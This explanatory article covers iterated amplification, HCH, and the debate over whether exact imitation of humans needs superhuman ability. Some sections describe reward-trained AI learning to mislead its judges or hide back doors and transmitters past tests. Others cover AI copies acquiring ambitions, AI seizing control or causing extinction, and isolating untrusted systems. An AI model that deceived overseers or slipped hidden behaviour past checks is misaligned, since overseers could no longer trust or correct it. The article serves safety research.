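# Whether iterated amplification needs superhuman imitation of humans

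## Iterated amplification and the part imitation plays in it

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that no person could do, or even judge, without help. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), developed the idea in essays from 2016 onward. He and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published the first experiments in 2018.

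Iterated amplification was proposed for tasks that lack a training signal, which is the measure of performance a machine-learning system uses to improve. In the game of Go a program can compute that signal, and for labelling photographs a person can supply it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks where neither source works, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can understand the whole task well enough to judge a system's performance, and the results take years to arrive. Developers usually use a proxy instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano proposed getting the signal from a person who has AI helpers.

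### The loop

The scheme begins with a human, H, and a weak model, A[0]. In the amplification step, H receives a question, breaks it into smaller questions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, A[n], and composes a final answer from the replies. This combination of H and the copies is usually called Amplify(H, A[n]). It is slow and expensive, but if all goes well it is more capable than A[n] on its own. In the distillation step, the developers train a new model, A[n+1], to produce the combination's answer in one fast step. A[n+1] then replaces A[n], and the loop starts again.

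A small puzzle, adapted from a task in the 2018 paper, illustrates the loop. Eight people pass parcels by a fixed rule: person 1 hands to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 5, and 5 back to 1. H must work out who holds person 1's parcel after five passes. H can take at most three steps before answering, and each step is either looking up one pass or asking a helper a question.

In the first round, the helper, A[0], returns gibberish, so H works alone. H cannot follow the parcel through five passes but can answer questions about two or three. For example, H looks up person 1, then person 4, and finds that person 7 has the parcel after two passes. The developers collect many such answers and train A[1] to give them immediately.

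In round two, H gets the five-pass question again. H asks one copy of A[1] who holds person 1's parcel after two passes, and the reply is 7. H asks another copy where a parcel that starts with person 7 will be after two passes, and the reply is 6. H then looks up the last pass, from 6 to 3, and answers "person 3", which is correct. The developers train A[2] on this answer and on others covering four to seven passes. The third round extends the range to fifteen passes and the fifth to sixty-three, though H never takes more than three steps.

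The puzzle is easy to follow because anyone patient enough could check its answers, but that also makes it a poor guide to the intended use. Suppose instead that the question is which of two transit designs is better. H might ask the helpers how useful each design is, what each would cost and what could go wrong. H would then have to make value judgements about how to weigh benefits against costs and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues explain that the objective is only implicit in how the human divides the question and combines the replies, and they hope the model learns the goal along with the skill.

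AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, ran a similar loop in which a slow search improved on a fast network's moves and the network then learned to match the search. But the rules of Go determine who wins, which gives the program a score from outside the loop. Amplification has no such score. If A[1] has learned H's judgement slightly wrongly, nothing external will correct it, and A[2] will learn from a combination that includes the mistake. Amplification therefore depends heavily on how well each model copies the system before it.

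The loop also works only if each combination is better than the model inside it. According to Christiano and colleagues, even a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one copy gives a useful signal. The copies can work one after another, without the internal politics of a human team. Whether people can break up every hard problem in this way is a separate, open question.

### HCH, the idealised limit

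Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which each new model learns only to imitate the amplified version of the previous model. This version is the easiest to reason about because one can unroll each model into the people it stands in for. If A[0] contributes nothing and H consults two copies each time, A[1] stands in for one person working alone, A[2] for three people (H and two copies of A[1]), A[3] for seven, and A[n] for 2ⁿ − 1. A[20] would stand in for a little over a million people, each handling one small piece of the task.

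Christiano named the end point of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers a question with access to a machine that answers exactly as that same human would with access to the same machine, and so on without end. Hubinger describes it as a massive tree of humans consulting one another. He says that training would reach HCH only with a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which means infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is therefore a standard for measuring real systems, and nobody expects to build it.

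With this standard, we can separate two worries that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the tree itself would be trustworthy. Hubinger hopes it would be, because all the optimisation in the tree comes from humans, whom developers can choose and instruct. He concedes that these people might carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, and that a tree of people might never reproduce an intuitive flash of insight. The second worry is how far a trained model will be from the tree, and how that distance affects its safety. The argument about superhuman imitation concerns this second worry.

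### Imitation or reward

Distillation can train the new model by imitation or by reward. With imitation, the developers show the new model a question and the answer from Amplify(H, A[n]), then adjust the model until its output matches. With reward, the new model produces its own answer, the amplified system scores it or rates how much it approves, and training pushes the model towards higher-scoring answers. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, through ordinary supervised learning, but suspected that many important applications would require learning a reward function from the amplified system and training the model to maximise it. Hubinger lists approval-based amplification as a separate proposal.

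Imitation looked safer than training on reward, which counts any high-scoring output as a success, even one that exploits a blind spot in the judge. For example, the judge may confirm that a program does what H wanted but miss that it also does something else, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem. A stronger learner will find more such outputs. Imitation training penalizes any output that H would never have given, however clever it is. A perfect copy would give the same answers as H, so its answers would be just as well-meant.

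Hubinger calls a model "myopic" if it determines its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and non-myopic if it chooses outputs for their consequences. He suggests that overseers might find it easier to verify myopia than to catch deception directly. This was a conjecture about tools that did not yet exist, but it shows why imitation attracted people who worried about reward.

Imitation was also familiar. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) observed that much of machine learning already consisted of it: object-recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He thought such methods might stop working as they scaled up, and that developers would then replace or supplement them, but he did not expect them to become dangerous. This is only partly reassuring about iterated amplification. A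 system can reproduce a labeller's output of a word or two without reproducing much of the labeller, whereas the H of iterated amplification plans, delegates and weighs values.

Amplification is a response to the limit Christiano had in mind, which is that a plain imitator has little prospect of surpassing the person it copies. It still uses imitation but changes the target from a person to a person with helpers, then to a person with better helpers. Each change makes the target more capable and presumably harder to copy.

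### Exact, approximate and benign

Exact imitation means producing outputs with the same probabilities as the human, given the same inputs. If H calls a particular line in a computer's log file suspicious seven times in ten, an exact imitator of H calls it suspicious at the same rate. The probabilities have to match for every other input too, including those unlike anything H has ever seen.

The difference between an approximate imitator and the human means little without a stated way to measure it. An imitator that agrees with H on 99% of questions might be a little careless on all kinds of questions, or it might be flawless except on one rare kind, where it always does something H would find appalling.

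The third term, benign, describes a model's aims, whereas the first two describe resemblance. The overseer is the human or amplified system that judges and trains the next model. A model is benign if it is not optimising for anything its overseer would object to, even if it is incompetent. A model that loses count of the parcels is benign, but one that counts correctly and words its answers to make H depend on it more is not. Resemblance and benignness can each occur without the other, since an exact copy of a malicious person would be malicious and a clumsy copy of a decent one might do no harm beyond its mistakes.

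### The 2018 experiment

The experiment by Christiano and colleagues used imitation at two points. The main model learned to copy the amplified system, as the scheme requires. A second model, which they called H′, learned to copy H's part in the procedure, so that the expert would not have to be present for every training example. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered sampled questions with the help of the current model, and the researchers recorded each subquestion, each reply and the final answer.
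2. They trained H′ on these records to predict what H would ask next and what H would finally answer.
3. H′ then took H's seat and, with the current model as its helper, answered a much larger number of questions.
4. The main model learned from those questions and answers.

H′ had the easier job because it only had to learn how to split a question and combine the replies, not how to solve the whole task. But the helper's replies changed as the helper improved, so the researchers had to keep updating H′ throughout.

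They tried the procedure on five toy problems, which they made harder in stages. The table gives the final size of each problem, a simplified account of how H divided it, and how often H was consulted during training.

| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after up to 63 applications of a fixed reshuffling of 64 elements? | Ask about half the applications, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
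| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the tree containing a given point, among 64 points? | Ask for a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
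| Wildcard search | What do a function's values sum to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

H could also ask a few primitive questions, such as where one application of the reshuffling sends an element, and immediately get the true answer. H had to get all other answers from the model.

The loop learned all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues compared it with a model trained directly on the correct answers and found that the loop was at worst modestly slower to learn and used roughly twice the computation per question. That model needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas the loop queried H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable without an external objective, which was far from obvious beforehand.

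The training curves also show how errors build up. The main model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was one level down, because it needed several correct replies at once. If each of two replies is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right about 98% of the time. The errors on these puzzles were plain mistakes, and training worked despite them.

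The experiment provides much less evidence about imitating people, because no people took part. H was a hard-coded algorithm with a short list of rules for each task, so H′ learned to predict a small program. Christiano and colleagues state that their results do not show whether humans can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways they would do it. They add that modelling a real H might require a high-quality language model. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes using actual humans as a complication that the team had put off and planned to take up later.

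The experiment also did not test for benignness. The researchers scored the model on correct answers, and they point out that it may reach those answers in a completely different way from H, since the step-by-step division only generates training data. This freedom is an advantage for finding the shortest path through a network, but when a model is supposed to inherit a person's good intentions, a matching answer does not show how the model reached it.

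Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2018 that an AI able to imitate a human exactly would have to be far more capable than a human, and so would be dangerous before the scheme could begin. He argued that a rough imitation would avoid this problem but might lose the good intentions that made imitation attractive. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was out of reach. He replied that the scheme needs only imitators that do no harmful optimisation of their own, however many mistakes they make, and a more capable overseer that examines how they arrive at their actions, which is called informed oversight.

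## What an exact copy of a human would guarantee

Despite his objection, Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a person, if anyone could build one, would be as trustworthy as the person. He said he would be willing to trust Christiano or another researcher, Carl Shulman, with enormous power, expecting them to hand it back later, so an exact copy of either would deserve the same trust. He did not think this held for a system that learns to maximise Christiano's approval, and this difference interested him more than anything else in the proposal.

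The argument works because exactness covers every property of an output, including those nobody has thought to check. If the copy is exact, its probability P_C(a | x) of giving output a on input x equals the person's probability P_H(a | x), for every a and x. For any set B of harmful outputs, the chance that the copy's output falls in B is the sum of P_C(a | x) over B, which equals the same sum for the person, even if nobody can recognise the members of B. This also holds for long series of actions, provided the copy matches the person at each step given everything that has happened so far. The copy is therefore no more likely to carry out a year-long scheme than the person would be in the same position.

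A system that maximises a person's approval is not guaranteed to behave as that person would, because the person's conduct affects the result only through the scores they give. If a misleading report wins more approval than an honest one, the system learns to mislead, even if the person would never write such a report.

An exact copy would have the person's faults as well as their virtues. If a programmer would hide a back door in one program in a million, so would the copy. Amplification multiplies the opportunities for such a lapse, so A[20], which stands in for a little over a million people, would produce about one for every question it answered. Developers would therefore have to choose the person carefully and arrange the work so that a single lapse could not spoil the answer.

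### The X-and-only-X problem

Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily score a program by running it on many scrambled cubes, checking that it solves them and deducting points for extra moves. Yudkowsky imagined a program that does well on this test and also manipulates the computer's memory so that the hardware gives off mobile-phone signals, which do not affect the score.

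In Yudkowsky's terms, solving the cube is X and sending the signals is Y. The developer can test for X, but wants a program that was optimised for X and only X. No simple formula applied to the finished program can establish that, because Y could be almost anything. A test for radio signals would catch this program but miss one that left a security hole for somebody to use later.

Yudkowsky also thought careful teams would be at a competitive disadvantage. A careless team can start at once by using the test for X as its training signal, while a careful team first has to solve new basic problems. He thought it very plausible that difficulties of this kind would add two years to a careful team's work.

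Exact imitation removes the problem because the developer no longer searches for whatever scores highest on X. A programmer writing a cube solver does not want to add a transmitter and probably would not know how. The copy's programs would contain transmitters exactly as often as the programmer's do, which is almost never, and the same is true for every other Y.

Christiano instead described reinforcement learning (training on reward) as optimising an agent only for X, but being liable to produce an agent that itself optimises for Y. Both kinds of optimisation then shape what the agent does. For example, suppose a firm hires contractors purely on the speed of their cube solvers. A contractor who wants access to the firm's network could write very fast solvers in order to be hired again, and hide a transmitter in each.

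The two accounts suggest different remedies. Yudkowsky's emphasizes the lack of a test for hidden properties of an output, while Christiano's focuses on the agent's reasoning and so suggests informed oversight.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would also get around the problem. If an imitator acted on a private aim through its outputs, it would give some of them more or less often than the person would, so it would no longer be an exact imitator. Yudkowsky considered it an open and important question how fast this protection weakens as the match becomes less exact. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a reward-trained system close to a predictive model of a trusted person does not give the same assurance as keeping it close to the person.

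### The human in the machine's place

"What the human would do" needs a definition when the machine is, say, a warehouse robot, because a human doesn't have a robot's body. Christiano gave one in *Against mimicry*, an essay about a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He imagined the user operating the machine by remote control, pursuing their own interests as usual but acting only through the machine's outputs, such as commands to its motors. The copycat has to predict those outputs.

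The user often knows things that the machine's sensors do not pick up. Christiano proposed that the copycat predict the user's behaviour from the sensor readings it does have. This makes the task well defined but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the operator of a warehouse robot hears a colleague shout "stop" on one trip in a hundred, and stops the robot. The robot has no microphone, and nothing else in its readings reveals the shout. The best possible prediction is a 1% chance of stopping on every trip. A robot following this prediction exactly will stop as often as the operator did, but at random, and will almost always drive on when somebody shouts. The guarantee therefore holds only if the human and the copy have the same relevant information, or if the human supplies the training examples while seeing only what the machine sees.

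A person may also be bad at operating the machine. Robots already performed tasks that would be very difficult for someone steering them by hand. Christiano suggested that the machine could instead imitate a person with an AI assistant. One system would handle basic motions, the person would use it to do something more complicated, and a second system would learn from what the person and the first system did together. Amplification applies the same method to answering questions.

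Christiano thought the main attraction of the copycat was that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. He considered this protection unusually simple and robust, but judged the approach seriously flawed because real machines cannot match people exactly. Even with an exact match, the protection depends on how the user would behave in the machine's situation, which may be very strange.

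### Workers who live for one day

In conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano described what a large amplified system might look like before training compresses it into a single model. Each worker lives for one day and passes messages to other workers, and nobody has an overview of the whole system. As Yudkowsky understood it, the limit was one day because developers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month.

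Yudkowsky called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name comes from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who speaks only English follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, so that the system as a whole seems to understand Chinese. If the room's output is a meal order, the person inside cannot express their own taste in food through it.

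On this argument, copying every worker exactly would give no assurance about the network they form, because a worker's good intentions apply only to what the worker understands. Yudkowsky's example was a network of bright workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that takes calculus to understand. If the network did invent it, no worker could tell whether the network was using it for good or ill. Letting the workers depart from their instructions would not help much, because they would not know when to do so.

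Christiano replied that he was not relying on the principle that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He accepted that well-meaning workers could together carry out a harmful search without intending to. He thought harmful aims arise from specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He thought the disagreement was really about whether people can divide difficult intellectual work into suitable pieces, and he proposed to settle it by experiment on simple tasks.

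The 2018 experiment did not settle what an exact copy of a human would guarantee, because it used a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human. Yudkowsky's example shows that exact copies of good people are not enough, but not that every way of organising them would fail.

### People in extreme circumstances

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, questioned whether the individual worker would be reliable. Machine-learning systems tend to perform well on inputs that resemble their training data and badly on inputs that are unusual or designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He had thought of human failings as like software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but he came to suspect that people behave sensibly only within a small, poorly defined range of situations and often behave badly outside it.

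Dai pointed out that AI could push people out of that range by giving them power faster than they develop morally, or by producing wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. He also gave an example without manipulation, in which a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the game is saved but never resumed, or if identical creatures exist in other copies of the game. A person's instincts developed in a world without such creatures and may not help answer these questions. An exact copy would have the same instincts and make the same mistakes.

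Another researcher replied that the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and often notice when a situation is beyond their competence. Dai agreed that these abilities help, but doubted that they would protect people against a powerful system searching for weaknesses. He suggested Nazism and cults as possible cases where human manipulators had already overcome them. Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs. He said his scheme would need to train the people who supply its examples, and to use them in ways that tolerate their remaining failings.

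Michael Cohen was more optimistic. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), he proposed recording groups of people at work on a computer, learning to predict their keystrokes, and then running many fast copies of them to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Dai asked whether copies that managed other copies would realise that they were probably copies too, and whether they might panic or develop ambitions of their own. Cohen replied that an accurate copy would suspect this only if the real people, shown the same evidence, would suspect it too. He did not believe that well-adjusted people would kill everyone, however strange their circumstances became.

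Cohen added that operators could control the copies with rewards and punishments. He compared this to maintaining authority over a very large human population, and thought societies had already solved that problem. Dai answered that no solution had been very robust, and that holding so much power might corrupt the operators. Dai's reply seems stronger, because if safety depends on controlling billions of copies, the good character of the people who were copied is no longer enough to ensure it.

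In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Marcus Hutter later made a narrower claim, limited to extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human on both counts. They apply this argument to advanced imitators in general, not only exact ones.

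In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter, a commenter named Matthew objected that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what a person would do with that ability. He expected that at least one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could. He still thought imitation was probably safe, but mainly because he did not expect it to produce godlike powers. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that most people lose interest in more wealth well before that point, and that a good imitator would also acquire power gradually, as people do.

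Matthew's objection undermines the historical half of the argument. The claim that few people would choose extinction is much more plausible, but it is also an extrapolation, since nobody has ever had that choice. An exact copy is guaranteed to do what the person would do with total power, but that is reassuring only if we already know what the person would do.

One response is to keep the people, and so their copies, in circumstances they can handle. Dai suggested giving ultimate control of an AI to idealised humans, such as simulated people who live with company in a familiar, supportive environment and meet new experiences only when they are ready. He thought that running this simulation directly would take too much computation, so the AI would have to learn from real people in the meantime. Amplification could offer a little of the same protection by giving each worker only small, ordinary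 questions. But the smaller and more ordinary the question, the less the worker can tell about its purpose, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about the bureaucracy.

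## Why exact imitation may demand more than human ability

Yudkowsky's 2018 argument starts with Honinbo Shusaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century Japanese Go player. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku than one whose play a scholar could not tell from his. An imitator must find the move Shusaku would have chosen, even when it is a bad one, while a program that only has to win can choose any good move, including moves he never considered.

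Yudkowsky's next example was a pocket calculator. A person is much smarter than a calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. In his view, this is because an imitator needs all of its target's abilities in addition to its own.

He applied the same reasoning to a strict version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected any realistic AI able to pass would be smarter than the humans in the test, and probably smarter than any human on Earth. It would need every human ability the judge could test in the time available, in addition to any other abilities it had. In iterated amplification, that time would be a worker's single day. The imitation would also have to preserve the person's good character, even under the unusual strain of working inside an enormous bureaucracy of copies.

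Yudkowsky's last argument was about the learner. A learning system chooses among hypotheses, which are candidate explanations of how its examples came about. It can find the true explanation only if it can represent that explanation, a condition called realizability. The true explanation of H's answers is H's brain, so a learner that imitates H exactly must be able to represent something equivalent to a whole human brain. Yudkowsky could not see how such a learner could be less than a superintelligence. He did not think imitating less intelligent people would help much. He expected that even imitating people with an IQ of 90 for one day would require an AI that could do powerful engineering and slip harmful things past its overseers.

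### A delay and a circular requirement

If Yudkowsky was right, exact imitation would become possible only after other kinds of dangerous AI. A careful team would have to wait for a learner powerful enough to copy a person, while less careful teams could already build dangerous systems with weaker learners.

The scheme would also be circular. If only a superintelligence can imitate H exactly, developers need one before the first round of amplification. They cannot use amplification to make that superintelligence trustworthy, because amplification cannot start with anything weaker.

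One solution Yudkowsky considered was to isolate the untrusted system and use only its imitations. He thought the isolation would have to be extremely strict, and that the system could not be allowed to choose which questions to ask people, so it would have to learn from whatever examples the developers gave it. The other solution was to find a different way to direct a powerful AI safely at imitating people. That method would be solving the alignment problem, and he asked why developers would not use it to align a powerful AI directly.

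He therefore expected the project to never start if its developers waited for enough computing power and data, to fail if they used weak AIs as imitators, or to kill everyone if they used a superintelligence. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was too demanding to rely on, so the two men did not argue about how demanding it was. But how demanding it is also matters for approximate imitation, because it affects how much fidelity developers have to give up before an imitator becomes safe to build.

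### Predicting, matching and fooling

"Imitating a person" can mean at least three different tasks. Suppose someone asks H to pick a random number from 1 to 1,000, and H says 637.

- **Predicting the very words** means saying "637" in advance, or at least giving it a high probability. Nobody knows H well enough to do this, and H could not do it either before choosing.
- **Matching the probabilities** means picking each number as often as H would. If H picks 637 once in 200 attempts, so must the imitator.
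- **Fooling a judge** means picking a number that the judge would believe came from H. Almost any number will do unless the judge has seen many of H's choices.

Exact imitation, as defined earlier, means giving each possible answer with the same probability as H. H does this just by answering, without needing to know the probabilities. A machine that reproduced H's brain neuron by neuron would do it too, and would be exactly as capable as H. So, in principle, exact imitation of a human does not require superhuman ability.

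In the calculator example, a second calculator of the same model can imitate the first one perfectly, even though it has no other abilities. A person finds it hard because a person is built differently and has to reconstruct the calculator's abilities out of human ones. The person lacks speed and memory, but anyone who knows the rules of long multiplication can imitate a calculator with enough paper. Imitating a very different kind of system may therefore take more time without requiring deeper understanding.

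The Shusaku example shows that an exact copy may be harder to build than a stronger player, even though the copy would play only as well as Shusaku. Yudkowsky worries about how much ability the copy needs internally to choose Shusaku's moves, which depends on how it is built.

Yudkowsky's argument about representing brains also needs another step. A blank computer with enough memory can hold any program of the right size, including a simulated brain, but it is not a superintelligence. The difficulty is finding H's program among all the others from only a sample of H's behaviour. The argument therefore demands more than human ability from an imitator built unlike a human, or from the learner that has to find H's program.

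### How log loss scores an imitator

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. During training, it reads existing text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its score is usually the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The model loses nothing if it gave the right token a probability of 1, one bit if it gave it 1/2, and two bits if it gave it 1/4.

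In the earlier example, H calls a certain line in a log file suspicious seven times in ten. A model that gives "suspicious" a probability of q has an average loss of −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q).

| Probability the model gives to "suspicious" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 |

The model does best by giving H's true rate, 0.7. It still loses 0.88 bits on average, and greater intelligence would not reduce this loss, because H's answer is that uncertain to anyone who sees only the line. This unavoidable loss is the entropy of H's answer. Any additional loss comes from the mismatch between the model's probabilities and H's, and is called the KL divergence. It is zero only when the two match.

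For a fixed input, then, exact imitation minimizes average log loss, and no further ability can lower it. But more information can. Suppose H calls the line suspicious nine times in ten in the morning and five times in ten in the afternoon, and works both shifts equally often. A model that also gets the time of day as input can reduce its average loss to 0.73 bits. A model that also had data on how H had slept might reduce it further. Each of these models could imitate H exactly, given its own input. Developers who want to copy H only have to decide which information counts as the input, and don't have to reduce the uncertainty that remains about H's answers.

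Entropy sets the minimum loss, but it does not measure how difficult it is for a model to reach that minimum. Reaching it is sometimes far harder than anything the writer did.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

The clearest examples are in Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He was responding to people who thought that a language model trained on human text could never become smarter than the humans who wrote it.

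One example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short, random-looking code. The function is quick to compute, but with a good one nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the text. Suppose a writer makes up a random string of 20 letters, runs the function once to get its hash, and posts the hash followed by the string. A model that reads the post from left to right sees the hash first and then has to predict the string. The hash almost certainly matches only one such string, so the lowest achievable loss is close to zero bits. To reach it, the model would have to search through about 2 × 10²⁸ strings. A model that treats every letter as equally likely loses about 94 bits.

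The laws of probability allow the same post to be built up in either order:

P(string) × P(hash | string) = P(hash) × P(string | hash)

Suppose a page shows a hash followed by the text it was computed from. The writer can choose the text first and then compute its hash, and both steps are easy. A model that predicts the page in order has to produce the hash first and then work out the text from it, which is practically impossible. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of a list in which the product of two prime numbers comes before the primes themselves. Anybody with a computer can multiply two large primes, but recovering them from their product can be extremely hard.

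Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN that produces whole posts could pick the string before computing its hash, as the writer did, leaving no flaw for the second network to detect. He concludes that GPTs have a much harder training task than GANs. Christiano replied that a GAN which has to continue a given text convincingly faces an even harder task than a GPT. If the text already contains the hash, the GAN must produce the right string, with no partial credit for assigning probability to several candidates. Fooling the second network is then practically impossible, though it can be easy when the GAN writes the whole post.

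In iterated amplification, the imitator receives the same question as H and writes the whole answer. If it can keep private notes, it can choose a string, compute the hash and then write both in the required order. It will match the probabilities of H's answers without reversing any hash, so the hash example is not evidence that imitating H requires superhuman ability.

It does show that the training method matters. Training the imitator by log loss on H's finished answers alone still penalises it for failing to predict the string after the hash. Developers can avoid this by asking H to write down the string first, in a record that the imitator also learns from. The guarantee described earlier has a similar condition. If a copy takes over from H halfway through an answer, after the hash but before the string, it can continue as H would only if it inherits H's notes.

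Other examples in the essay depend on a difference in information. Yudkowsky points to the results sections of scientific papers and to news stories about a particular day, whose writers had already seen what happened and did not have to predict it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a later restatement of the argument, uses doctors writing up their cases. A doctor who knows that the biopsy found a tumour can easily report it, but a model that has read only the symptoms has to make the diagnosis. An imitator that receives the biopsy report and everything else the doctor saw does not have this disadvantage.

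Internet text also comes from millions of unknown writers. Yudkowsky thought that working out exactly who was writing would often take more thought than the writing itself. Developers who want to imitate one particular H can avoid most of this difficulty by collecting examples only from H.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that, having heard the first three words and perhaps read everything the person has posted on social media, gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. That prediction would be superhuman, but an exact imitator only has to make up words of the same kind at the same rates as the speaker.

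### Hours of drafting and a few hundred steps

Much of the text on the internet took people hours or days to write. GPT-4, then the newest GPT model, had to predict each token in a fixed number of sequential steps, which Yudkowsky put at about 200. He observed that a person might spend an hour writing a rap battle, while training rewards a GPT for being clever enough to predict the lines on the fly.

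The number of steps per token is a smaller obstacle for a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Such a model can draft a line, reject it and try another, as a person does. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, describes a way to measure how useful this kind of preparation is. A model reads the opening of a technical paper and writes a forecast of what follows. A separate scoring model then assigns a probability to the real continuation, once with the forecast and once without it. If the forecast raises the probability, it carried some information about the continuation. As a control, the scoring model also gets a piece of recent context instead of the forecast. The method measures how well a model predicts a paper, so a forecast could score well without resembling anything the author thought.

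In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested a related comparison between a model that predicts the outcome of a news story directly and one that predicts how a person would reason about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, the model gets some of its ability by copying useful steps of human thinking, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people there. Christiano thought direct prediction would sometimes win, because models pick up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. He still expected copied reasoning to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important tasks. A model that works this way can imitate a person without being better at reasoning than that person.

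Finished text rarely includes the writer's discarded drafts and private thoughts, so a model trained on it has to guess most of the steps that produced it. Iterated amplification can supply more of those steps, because the model that imitates H can learn from a record of each subquestion and reply, as it did in the 2018 experiment.

However, distillation brings the drafting problem back, because the new model has to fit the work of H and many helpers into far fewer steps. Developers could let it think for longer, but if it needs as long as H and the helpers did, distillation has saved no time. This part of the 2023 argument applies to iterated amplification, though more to the main model than to the imitation of H. It is also a reason to expect mistakes, since a model with too few steps may get the answer wrong.

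### Can "being human" be easier than "predicting text"?

Yudkowsky concluded from his examples that the task used to train GPTs is harder than being an actual human, and called this "naked mathematical truth". Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this was "just wrong". He agreed that training on human text does not limit a model to human intelligence, but did not think the comparison of tasks supported that conclusion.

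Kulveit pointed out that human brains, among other things, predict their next sensory inputs. To do this perfectly, a brain would need to understand everything that can be understood in the observable universe. For example, a friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs particle, and that data depended on an immense number of particle collisions and a complicated array of detectors. Perfect prediction is therefore an unlimited task for both brains and GPTs. Kulveit thinks they differ in what they predict, how they are built and how much computation they have available.

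The same parallel appears elsewhere. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, which Kulveit cited, has a table matching terms for language models with terms for the brain, in which "next token in training data" is paired with "sensory input". *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction to predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensation and adjusting itself when it is wrong. It calls the two very close but inexact analogues.

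In the exchange that followed, Kulveit said that comparing the difficulty of the "GPT task" with that of "being an actual human" seemed mostly like a type error, the programming term for an operation on the wrong kind of thing, such as adding a number to a word. Predicting the next word has no particular difficulty until somebody specifies how well it must be done. A fair comparison would set a level for each task, such as predicting sensations well enough to live as a typical human and predicting text as well as GPT-4. Kulveit thought these were hard to rank because a human would fail at the second and GPT-4 would fail at the first. A phone can easily store a random 50,000-digit number, which no human can remember, but this does not make the phone more capable overall.

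Yudkowsky replied that he had meant something narrower. His point was that being human is not enough to solve the task GPTs are trained on, so training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. He agreed that the tasks humans evolved to solve are not easier in principle than that task if the standard for both is perfect performance. Kulveit did not dispute the narrower claim, but still did not think the original reasoning was valid.

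In a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that GPTs' training is harder than "the task of being a human", and the modest one that a human could not do what GPTs are trained to do. The reviewer also thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text. Another reader defended the disputed sentence as meaning that the task is harder than being a human who is only as good at it as humans are. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

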